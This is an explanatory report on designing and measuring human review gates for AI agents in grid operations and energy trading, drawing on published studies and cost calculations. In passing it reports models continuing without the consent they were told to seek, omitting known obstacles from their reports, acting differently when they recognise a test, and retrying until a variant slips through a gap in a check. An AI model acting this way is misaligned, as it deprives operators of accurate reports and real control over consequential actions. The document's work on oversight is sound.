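Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment didn't test the trade-off properly. The automation helped crews carry out written procedures and never failed, but a valve in the plant did. Working software should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the software itself is wrong. Each condition also had only eight crews, which makes it easy to miss a real difference. The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were. However, the operators' own ratings suggested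 that more automation left them less involved.

This objection is fair, and it is decisive for a review gate. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that trained crews can use a reliable tool without losing track of the plant, but it does not show whether they would notice bad advice. Of these studies, only the one with pilots tested that directly with professionals, and it found that they performed much worse when the advice was bad.

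Students can sometimes stand in for trained staff in experiments. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US nuclear regulator's test facility, concludes that students can help identify safety concerns related to workload. A test with students might therefore show that a review screen demands too much attention. But recognising an impossible switching plan takes knowledge of the grid, so a student's failure to recognise one would be weak evidence that an operator would also miss it.

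### When the person makes the result worse

A company that already has an accurate tool needs to know whether a person using the tool makes better decisions than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as in decision support.

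To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of the results. On this scale, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

The average covers two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

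Two tasks from a single study show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In 1,000 hotel reviews, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, and a person working with the AI would make 310. In 1,000 bird pictures, a person working with the AI would make 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

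This is encouraging for an experienced grid operator working with a mediocre tool, but less so for a battery trader whose software is right more often than the trader is. It fits what happened to the Texas traders who overrode their software during Winter Storm Fern and earned less. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews.

Later evidence supports the main finding. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, although only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone.

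The two analyses differ on some details. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between experiments in which the AI explained its answer and those in which it didn't. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation. They also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. Neither result proves cause and effect, because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so trained staff might gain more than the average.

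AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A larger problem for a control room is that the results vary enormously from one experiment to another, so the average can't predict what would happen with a particular tool and group of operators.

Average performance may also be the wrong measure for a review gate, whose main purpose is to stop rare, very expensive errors. Suppose a trader's changes to a tool's bids cost €200 a day on average, or €73,000 a year. If the same trader would also stop one €5 million error every 20 years, the review would save an average of €250,000 a year, more than it costs. An experiment with 100 ordinary bids would probably detect the cost but not this saving.

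### An inventory game that people improved

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which people improved the results of even a fairly good AI. Each of the 69 participants managed a shop's stock. In each period, they saw the current stock and recent sales and decided how many items to order. Each sale earned a profit, and each unsold item cost money to store. Some orders arrived late or never.

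The participants could draw on advice from a conventional algorithm and a language model. The algorithm estimated demand from past sales and recommended ordering enough to reach a target level, counting items already on their way. The language model received this recommendation along with the product description and the dates. It could keep or change the recommendation, and it gave reasons for its choice.

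Baek and colleagues compared three ways of involving a person:

- The person saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided.
- The person saw the algorithm's recommendation and the language model's version of it, with its reasons, and decided.
- The language model decided, and every four periods the person could give it written guidance.

Each participant played three games, one under each arrangement, with real sales data for three fashion products. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. They also ran the algorithm and the language model on the same games without a human player. The score is profit as a share of the ideal profit a shop would earn by meeting all demand and storing nothing.

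| Who decided | Advice or guidance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model | Algorithm | 0.482 |
| Language model | Algorithm, and guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person | Algorithm and language model | 0.534 |

Earnings were highest when a person made the decision after seeing the language model's proposal. They were about 11% higher than for the model alone and about 15% higher than for a person with only the algorithm's advice. Guiding the model every four periods brought no such benefit. The average score was slightly lower than without guidance, though the margins of error overlap.

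People helped most noticeably when the tools' assumptions about the situation were wrong. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes detected the problem, while participants often noticed it and ordered more. The error resembles the one at PJM, where dispatch software relied on solar power that wasn't available. Participants also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to the seasons, ordering fewer blazers for the summer.

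A higher average could still mean that weak players copied the model while strong players ignored it. In that case, nobody would have done better than both the model and their own unaided play. Baek and colleagues couldn't check this person by person, because nobody played the same game twice. Instead they calculated the smallest share of people who must have gained:

share who gained ≥ the largest value of *F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*)

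For any score *t*, *G*(*t*) is the share of people who scored *t* or less with the model's help. *F*(*t*) is the share who would have scored *t* or less whether they played with only the algorithm's advice or left the game to the model. For example, if *F*(0.5) is 70% and *G*(0.5) is 10%, at least 60% of people must have gained from combining their judgement with the model's. In the three games, this minimum was 60%, 30% and 36%.

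The average gain was less consistent. Measured against the better of the two alternatives for each person, it was clearly positive in only one game. In the blazer game, where the language model did very well alone, the estimate was slightly negative. People had less to add when the AI was strong, as Vaccaro and colleagues also found, so the study is less of an exception to their findings than its headline result suggests. The language models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Flash, were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

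Ordering stock is much like buying power for a wind farm. In both cases the buyer faces uncertain demand or output, loses money on shortages and surpluses, and may have information that the software lacks. A trader preparing day-ahead bids also has time to read a model's explanation, as the participants did.

The guidance arrangement is closer to supervising an intraday algorithm, but its poor result isn't a reason for traders to approve every order by hand. Baek and colleagues also note that a stronger model or more frequent guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

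The researchers counted any overall loss as zero so that a few disastrous games wouldn't dominate the average. A participant who lost heavily therefore got the same score as one who broke even. This limits what an energy company can learn from the experiment, because a company worried about an error like Kinect's would be most interested in the disastrous games.

### What an approval rate can show

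A very high approval rate doesn't show on its own whether people review an AI's actions carefully. An AI agent often asks its user for permission, for instance before it runs a command or changes a file, and a company can calculate how often people approve without running an experiment. If they approve nearly every request, they may be clicking out of habit, or they may be checking carefully and finding that nearly every request is fine.

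Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer who reads each request and judges it correctly approves 98%. A reviewer who refuses every fiftieth request without reading any also approves 98%, but will usually stop none of the harmful ones. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, only two percentage points higher than the careful reviewer's.

The approval rate becomes informative when something else is known about the requests. For instance, the 1.2% approval rate for plans that fell short of the required reserves shows much more about PJM dispatchers' judgement than their overall rate of 26%.

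Review time can also indicate whether people are checking the requests, since nobody can read a list of 300 battery instructions in two seconds. An approval rate that climbs from 90% to 99% over several months could mean that reviewers are increasingly approving requests out of habit, or that the supplier has improved the tool. To tell which, the company has to know how many of the requests were wrong, and the most direct way to know is to include some wrong ones on purpose.

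### What researchers have measured in control rooms

Experiments with power operators have mostly tested whether they can use a tool and whether they like it. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions, the Dutch tool that suggests changes in substation connections. All eight senior operators who used it at TenneT took part, in their own control room, so the results don't have to be extrapolated to trained staff.

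Each operator worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but all finished. The average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was lower, at 69. Three operators rated the tool's workload as minimal and its usability as excellent, though the researchers had picked two of those three because they had done so well on the tasks.

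These scores show that operators can navigate GridOptions, but not that they choose better remedies with it, because the test didn't compare them with operators working without it. The test also didn't include a case where the tool made poor suggestions. Viebahn and colleagues say that further tests could examine whether operators detect such cases, and that a stressful situation might produce different results.

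In a follow-up study by TenneT and Delft University of Technology, operators explained their reasoning aloud during two sessions in TenneT's control room (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*). Their decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could rely on the forecast. A day ahead, they have hours to think, but several weather forecasts may point to different overloads. Close to real time, they know which line has the problem but have only minutes to act.

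Operators have the most time to question a recommendation when they have the least reliable evidence to judge it by, which is a problem for human review. Koster and colleagues used the sessions to design screens that let operators set conditions and have the tool recalculate. They did not measure whether the new screens improve decisions.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States have worked out how to make such a measurement in a simulator. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that recommends remedies when contingency analysis finds a problem. An operator can often solve such a problem in several ways, so the researchers couldn't just mark each answer right or wrong. They recorded how long the operator took, how many changes the operator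 made to the grid, and how far the grid still exceeded its limits afterwards. They also used a chest strap to measure variations in heartbeat as a sign of mental effort.

The method would suit an experiment on human review very well, but PNNL tried it in a pilot with only one participant. A pilot that small can show that a screen is confusing, but not whether recommendations improve operators' decisions in general.

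PNNL's more recent work concerns training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator sessions with operators from four utilities. A trainer interrupted the operators to ask what had changed on the grid, what it meant and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The sessions tested how well operators understood the grid and included no AI advice. PNNL also plans to teach operators about AI, for example by having them study a model's correct and incorrect classifications.

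One planned measure could help researchers study human review. They would record which displays an operator opens after a simulated fault and compare them with the best sequence. The score is the number of correct steps divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missing steps. If the best sequence has five displays and an operator opens four of them plus one that wasn't needed, the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. In an experiment with AI advice, the same records would show whether operators looked at anything besides the tool before approving its recommendation.

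*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) used interviews and questionnaires to study how control room work is changing, focusing on organisations that run high-voltage grids. Operators saw a need for more automation because the grid is becoming so complex. But participants also expected automation to make the work more passive, which could cause difficulties when a system fails. This agrees with the 2014 meta-analysis, though it is a forecast by people in the industry rather than a measurement of their performance.

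There appears to be no published experiment in which grid operators received deliberately wrong advice from an AI tool, so nobody knows what share of bad switching recommendations an operator would catch, or how much that share would fall if the operator had two minutes instead of twenty. Energy trading has a similar gap because companies such as Ascend Analytics have no fully automated batteries for comparison.

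A good experiment would compare operators who have no tool, operators who see only the coming overload, and operators who also see a recommended remedy, with some of the warnings and remedies wrong. It is difficult to decide how many should be wrong. Suppose 1% of a real tool's recommendations are wrong and an operator reviews ten per shift. Researchers would have to observe 500 shifts to see how operators handle 50 wrong recommendations. If they made one recommendation in five wrong, 25 shifts would be enough. But operators who met two bad recommendations per shift would soon become suspicious of the tool and probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary work.

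## How should a review gate be built, and when is it worth the delay?

A good review gate uses software to stop plainly wrong actions, so that people have time for the ones that need judgement. Every review takes staff time and delays the action, and for small, frequent actions this can outweigh the losses that the review prevents.

### Six steps from proposal to log

A proposed action should go through these steps in order:

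1. The tool writes the action in a fixed format.
2. Software checks it against pre-set limits.
3. A display shows the expected effect, the evidence and the alternatives.
4. The reviewer approves, changes or rejects it.
5. If nobody responds in time, a safe default applies.
6. The software logs each step.

Suppose two parallel lines carry power to a city. Each line carries 60 megawatts and has a limit of 100. The tool proposes opening one of them to lower the voltage. If the power has no other route, the other line would then carry all 120 megawatts, 20% over its limit. The check in step 2 calculates this and blocks the action before it reaches the operator. Most operators would have rejected it anyway, but a tired one might see two lines at 60% of their limits and approve it.

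The same calculation shows that the grid already fails the N-1 test, because if a fault disconnected either line, the other would have to carry the same 120 megawatts. The operator therefore needs to see why the software blocked the proposal, even though there is nothing to approve.

The tool next proposes cutting the gas plant's output by 25 megawatts and making up the difference from a plant inside the city. The two lines would then carry 95 megawatts in total, and either could carry all of it if the other failed. This proposal passes the check and goes to the operator.

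Proposals need a fixed format because an instruction such as "turn the gas plant down a bit" can mean several things. A usable proposal includes the plant's name, its present and new output, the start and expiry times, and the age of the measurements behind it. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tests this kind of format in a control room assistant that works on a model of the Greek transmission network. A language model chooses among nine approved analysis tools, and separate software checks each request before running it. With the check on the requests' contents switched off, 18 of 36 malformed requests ran.

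A format check can't detect a well-formed proposal that differs from what the operator wanted. In three runs, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the user had named two. The software correctly held these proposals for approval, but only someone who compared them with the original request would have noticed the missing line. The display should therefore show the original request next to the proposal.

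Missing data should also stop an action. If the software treats a missing measurement as zero, a heavily loaded line can look empty. The Greek system leaves missing values blank, and it reports the result as unavailable, rather than as zero violations, when a simulation fails to reach a solution.

For the gas plant, the display could show that each line's flow would fall from 60 to 47.5 megawatts, and that the flow after a fault would fall from 120 to 95. It could offer a battery in the city as an alternative and note that the battery would run out after two hours. It should also include the option of doing nothing, along with its risk. The operator also needs line measurements that come directly from the grid, not through the tool.

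If the operator prefers a reduction of 15 megawatts, the software has to check the changed action again. The smaller reduction would fail, because one line would have to carry 105 megawatts after a fault. The grid can also change during the review. If the wind farms' output rises by 10 megawatts while the operator is reading, the original reduction of 25 megawatts is no longer enough. The software should therefore repeat the check just before it sends the command.

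Approval should cover only the exact action the operator saw. Mylonas and colleagues' software issues a single-use approval code for one user, one session, one tool and one set of values. The code expires after five minutes by default. The operator confirms in a separate prompt, so the agent can't treat a remark in the chat as consent.

Expiry is a safe default for the first proposal, since nobody needs that line open. For the second, expiry leaves the city dependent on both lines. A better default would be to alert a second person after two minutes. The company could also have the software arm an intertrip that disconnects the gas plant if one of the lines fails. But that default would be decision execution, so someone would have to set its limits beforehand.

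The log should include blocked and expired proposals as well as approved ones, and it should preserve the data as the reviewer saw them. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* also calls for tamper-evident logs, which reveal whether anyone has altered a record. Such a log protects the reviewer as well as the company, because investigators can see after an accident if the reviewer's screen displayed an old measurement.

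### What a language model adds to the problem

A language model can choose a calculation and explain the result, but the result should come from a solver. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) calls this solver-grounded design, in which a system reports a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed explicit verification.

The verification checks whether the result respects physical and operational limits and whether the number in the agent's text matches the solver's. For example, if the flow limit is 100 megawatts and the solver calculates a flow of 95 but the agent writes 59, the agent's number passes the first check but fails the second.

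In one of Rojas and colleagues' examples, the older model GPT-4o had to add up three electrical loads. It correctly gave their active power as 900 watts and apparent power as 913.2 volt-amperes, but it gave their reactive power as 100. The correct value, calculated from the other two, is √(913.2² − 900²), or about 154.7. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a reader still can't tell from the wording whether a number came from a solver or from the model.

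Mylonas and colleagues solved this by having the model refer to each result by a label, such as F1, which the software replaces with the value, its unit and its time. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a summary of the solver's results instead. This happened in 4 of 331 answers. When the researchers removed the whole layer of controls, only 39.2% of answers had support for all their numbers. The controls took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with about two seconds for the language model, so they add little delay.

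The model can retrieve a genuine number that isn't the one the user asked for. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, or about 3.5%, it chose the wrong source, date, hour or number of records. It once retrieved a solar forecast when the user had asked about wind. The screen shows the source of each number, so an operator could notice the mistake, but the experiment doesn't show how often operators would, because a script played the operator. The researchers plan to test this with real operators and to have the software ask a clarifying question when a request involves sources that are easy to confuse.

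Solvers also give wrong results when their inputs or assumptions are wrong, so engineers still have to check those. Some quantities, such as tomorrow's wind, have no solver because they can't be calculated from the laws of electrical circuits. For a wind forecast, a gate can only test whether it fits the wind farm's capacity and recent output, and show how large past errors were.

When a check fails, the agent may get a few more attempts. If none passes, the process should stop and report which check failed. Rojas and colleagues call this safe failure. Their agent for contingency problems repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%. In the other 22 cases, the operator needs to know that a problem remains, because a line that is less overloaded than before may still disconnect. Attempts should be limited because an agent that keeps trying variants may eventually find one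 that passes only because of a gap in the check.

The approval requirement should also be enforced outside the model. OpenAI suggests instructing GPT-6.2 Astra to check in before irreversible or destructive actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. That instruction is sensible, but a model may not follow it. OpenAI held back an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in tests it sometimes continued when it should have asked for consent, as iDNES.cz's *OpenAI na poslední chvíli zastavila Astru. Při testech překračovala zadání* reports.

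A company can give an agent direct access to tools that only read data or run calculations, and keep the credentials for breakers and exchanges behind the gate. In Mylonas and colleagues' experiment, the approval rule held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs with deliberate attempts to get around it. When the researchers removed the controls, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it, but this is weaker evidence because the result was nearly guaranteed by design: the controls were what stopped the action and requested approval. The actions were simulations and forecasts, so a system that switches real lines would need its own tests.

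### What the agent leaves out

Checking every number in an agent's report doesn't reveal what is missing from it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

A grid operator might ask an agent to test the gas plant's reduction against three possible faults. The data for the third fault are missing, so the agent tests two and reports that it found no overloads. Every number in the report matches the solver's output, but the operator approves the plan without knowing that the third fault is untested.

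The gate can prevent this by keeping its own list of required calculations and comparing the list with the solver's log. It would find that only two of the three had finished, and block the action. This works because the solver's log doesn't depend on the agent's account. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* similarly distinguishes explanations that rationalise a result from those that provide testable evidence.

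It also helps if another engineer can repeat the work without the agent. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that connects agents to a grid simulator used at RTE and can export a study as a separate program. The full results may be too long for a language model, so the software filters them first but keeps the details available on request. A reviewer needs this access in case the filter has removed something important.

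### Releasing a tool in steps

A company can introduce a tool in shadow mode, then let it advise, and only then let it act within pre-set limits. If the tool's choice in shadow mode differs from the operator's, an engineer should simulate both, because the operator may be wrong.

RTE has started even more cautiously, with agents that work only on simulations. Picault and Goubet plan to test the simulation tools without an agent first, then test whether an agent can complete a whole study with them, and finally whether staff find the result useful and easy to control. This order makes faults easier to locate, because a simulator error would otherwise look like an agent error. Picault and Goubet also want access to depend on a person's job, so that staff who run the grid can't use the planners' tools for changing its structure.

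Shadow mode has to last a long time to rule out rare errors. If a tool makes *n* proposals without an error, its lowest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.05 to the power of 1/*n*. Mylonas and colleagues use this formula for their safety rules, and 590 clean runs give them a lower bound of about 99.49%. To support a claim of at most one error in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 clean proposals, or 300 days at ten a day. The formula assumes the proposals are independent, but 300 days of mild weather provide little evidence about a storm, so the company also has to add simulated storms and faults.

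Agents built on language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Shadow mode uses live data, so it looks more like real use than a typical test does, but an agent could still notice that the grid never responds to its commands.

Once the tool starts advising operators, they review its proposals through the gate. The company can later let the tool carry out some types of action on its own, starting with small ones that are easy to reverse. A good record of adjusting batteries isn't a reason to let the same tool open power lines.

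After a major update, the tool should return to shadow mode, because an update can make one behavior worse without the overall result showing it. OpenAI's two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most tests of whether they behaved as intended, but they were worse at reporting obstacles.

### How to measure a gate

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is for the company to plant a few wrong proposals among the real ones and record the share of them that reviewers reject. The software has to cancel a planted error even if the reviewer approves it, so the safest places to start are a simulator and day-ahead plans.

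If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, but with so small a test the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. An average across error types can also be misleading, because reviewers may catch every order with an extra zero and miss every order based on a turbine that is out of service.

The company should also record how long each review takes. A very short review shows that the reviewer didn't check properly, but a long one is weaker evidence of a proper check, since the reviewer may have been on the phone.

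The company should also check whether overrides were right, for example by calculating what a rejected trade would have earned or simulating a rejected switching action. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, and they reject 7 of the wrong ones and 20 of the good ones. They caught 70% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 2% of the good proposals. This may be an excellent result if each error would have cost a million euros and each good proposal was worth a hundred euros, even though only 7 of the 27 rejections were right.

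### A cost test for review

The measurements can show whether review is worth its cost. Review pays if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* + *c*

*p* is the chance that a proposal is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and *L* is the loss from a wrong action. The left side is therefore the average loss that review prevents per proposal. On the right, *f* is the share of good proposals that reviewers wrongly reject, *G* is the benefit lost each time, and *c* is the cost of the review and its delay.

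Only errors that pass the automatic check count towards *p*. Kinect's bid, for example, would be a reason to add a pre-set limit. Once that limit was in place, stopping the same mistake would not count as a benefit of human review.

The table applies the test to a switching action and to an intraday purchase of two megawatt-hours. All the figures are illustrative. The cost of reviewing the trade is 20 seconds of a trader's time, at €60 an hour, plus €0.50 for price changes during the delay.

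| | Switching action | Small trade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | €2 million | €40 |
| Good proposals rejected (*f*) | 2% | 2% |
| Benefit lost each time (*G*) | €1,500 | €6 |
| Cost of review and delay (*c*) | €100 | €0.83 |
| Average loss prevented | €1,200 | €0.24 |
| Average cost of reviewing | €130 | €0.95 |

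Reviewing the switching action is clearly worth the delay. It would be worth it even if operators caught only 7% of the errors, so the company doesn't need a precise catch rate to decide.

Reviewing the trade costs about four times as much as it saves. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only €0.40 per trade. At 500 trades a day, reviewing them all would lose the company about €355 a day and take a trader nearly three hours.

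The trader can review the algorithm's settings each morning instead. Suppose the settings contain a serious error on one day in 500, each error would cost €50,000, and the trader catches 60% of them. The review then saves an average of €60 a day. The ten minutes it takes cost €10 of the trader's time, and mistakenly rejecting good settings might cost another €4 a day on average.

Reviewing the settings also helps with repeated errors, which the calculation for single trades treats as separate. A faulty algorithm may make the same €40 mistake 500 times and lose €20,000. A limit on its total position would stop this sooner than a trader reviewing one small order at a time.

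### When proposals arrive too quickly

The catch rate falls when reviewers have more proposals than they can read. Suppose an operator has 30 minutes an hour for reviews, needs five minutes to review a proposal properly, and catches 60% of the errors in the proposals reviewed. The operator can review six proposals an hour. If 12 arrive and the operator approves the other six unread, the overall catch rate falls to 30%. It falls to 12% with 30 proposals an hour and to 6% with 60.

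The operator could instead spend half as long on each of the 12 proposals, which might be enough to catch errors visible on the screen. But if it takes four minutes to reach the gas plant by phone, a two-and-a-half-minute review will miss every error that only the plant's staff could reveal.

An operator who refuses to approve unread proposals protects the catch rate but creates a queue. If 12 proposals arrive each hour and the operator reviews six, 24 are waiting after four hours. If the operator takes them in order, the newest will wait another four hours, and by then the overload may have disconnected the line. In the formula, the queue raises *c* instead of lowering *d*.

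A gate can pass the cost test even when badly overloaded. At 50 switching proposals an hour, the operator in this example would properly review six and catch about 7% of all errors. Review would still prevent an average loss of €144 per proposal, slightly more than its cost of €130, so the gate is better than no review. But the company would do better to select the six proposals that could cause the most damage and make sure the operator has time to review them.

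Daily averages can hide the problem because proposals tend to arrive together. A storm may produce 40 in one hour after a day with almost none. The tool is also more likely to be wrong in the unusual conditions a storm creates, so *p* can rise just as *d* falls. A company should therefore measure its gate during a simulated storm as well as on an ordinary shift.

### What the cost test leaves out

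The largest uncertainty is usually the chance of a rare error. If the switching tool is wrong once in 10,000 proposals instead of once in 1,000, review prevents an average loss of €120 but costs €130, so it costs slightly more than it saves. Even 3,000 clean proposals in shadow mode would not settle which rate is correct. The company should therefore repeat the calculation with several plausible error rates, and keep the review if being wrong about the rate could be disastrous.

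The average loss is also the same for a certain loss of €100 and a 1-in-10-million chance of losing €1 billion. The second could bankrupt the company, so the company may reasonably pay more than €100 to avoid it.

The company's own losses may be only a small part of the total. Suppose 1 in 10,000 bids is wrong and passes the automatic check, and each such bid costs the company €1 million and other companies and consumers another €5 million. If review catches 60% of these errors, it saves the company an average of €60 per bid. If reviewing a bid costs €100, the company has no financial reason to do it, even though review prevents an average of €360 in total losses. This gives regulators a reason to require checks that a company wouldn't choose for itself, or to make the company pay for more of the damage. The difference can be even larger for a blackout, in which customers lose far more than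 the grid company earns from them.

The formula doesn't account for responsibility either. The law or a company's rules may require a named person to make certain decisions, whatever the calculation shows. People may also reasonably want a human to decide whether to cut power to a hospital or a neighbourhood, even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. Giving the decision to a person only works if that person has time to understand it.

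Review can also have longer-term benefits. Operators who regularly work through proposals keep some of the skills they need when the tool fails, and their rejections can help the supplier find faults. A company could keep these benefits by reviewing a random sample of the small trades. At the costs in the table, checking 10 of the 500 trades each day would cost about €7 more than it saved.
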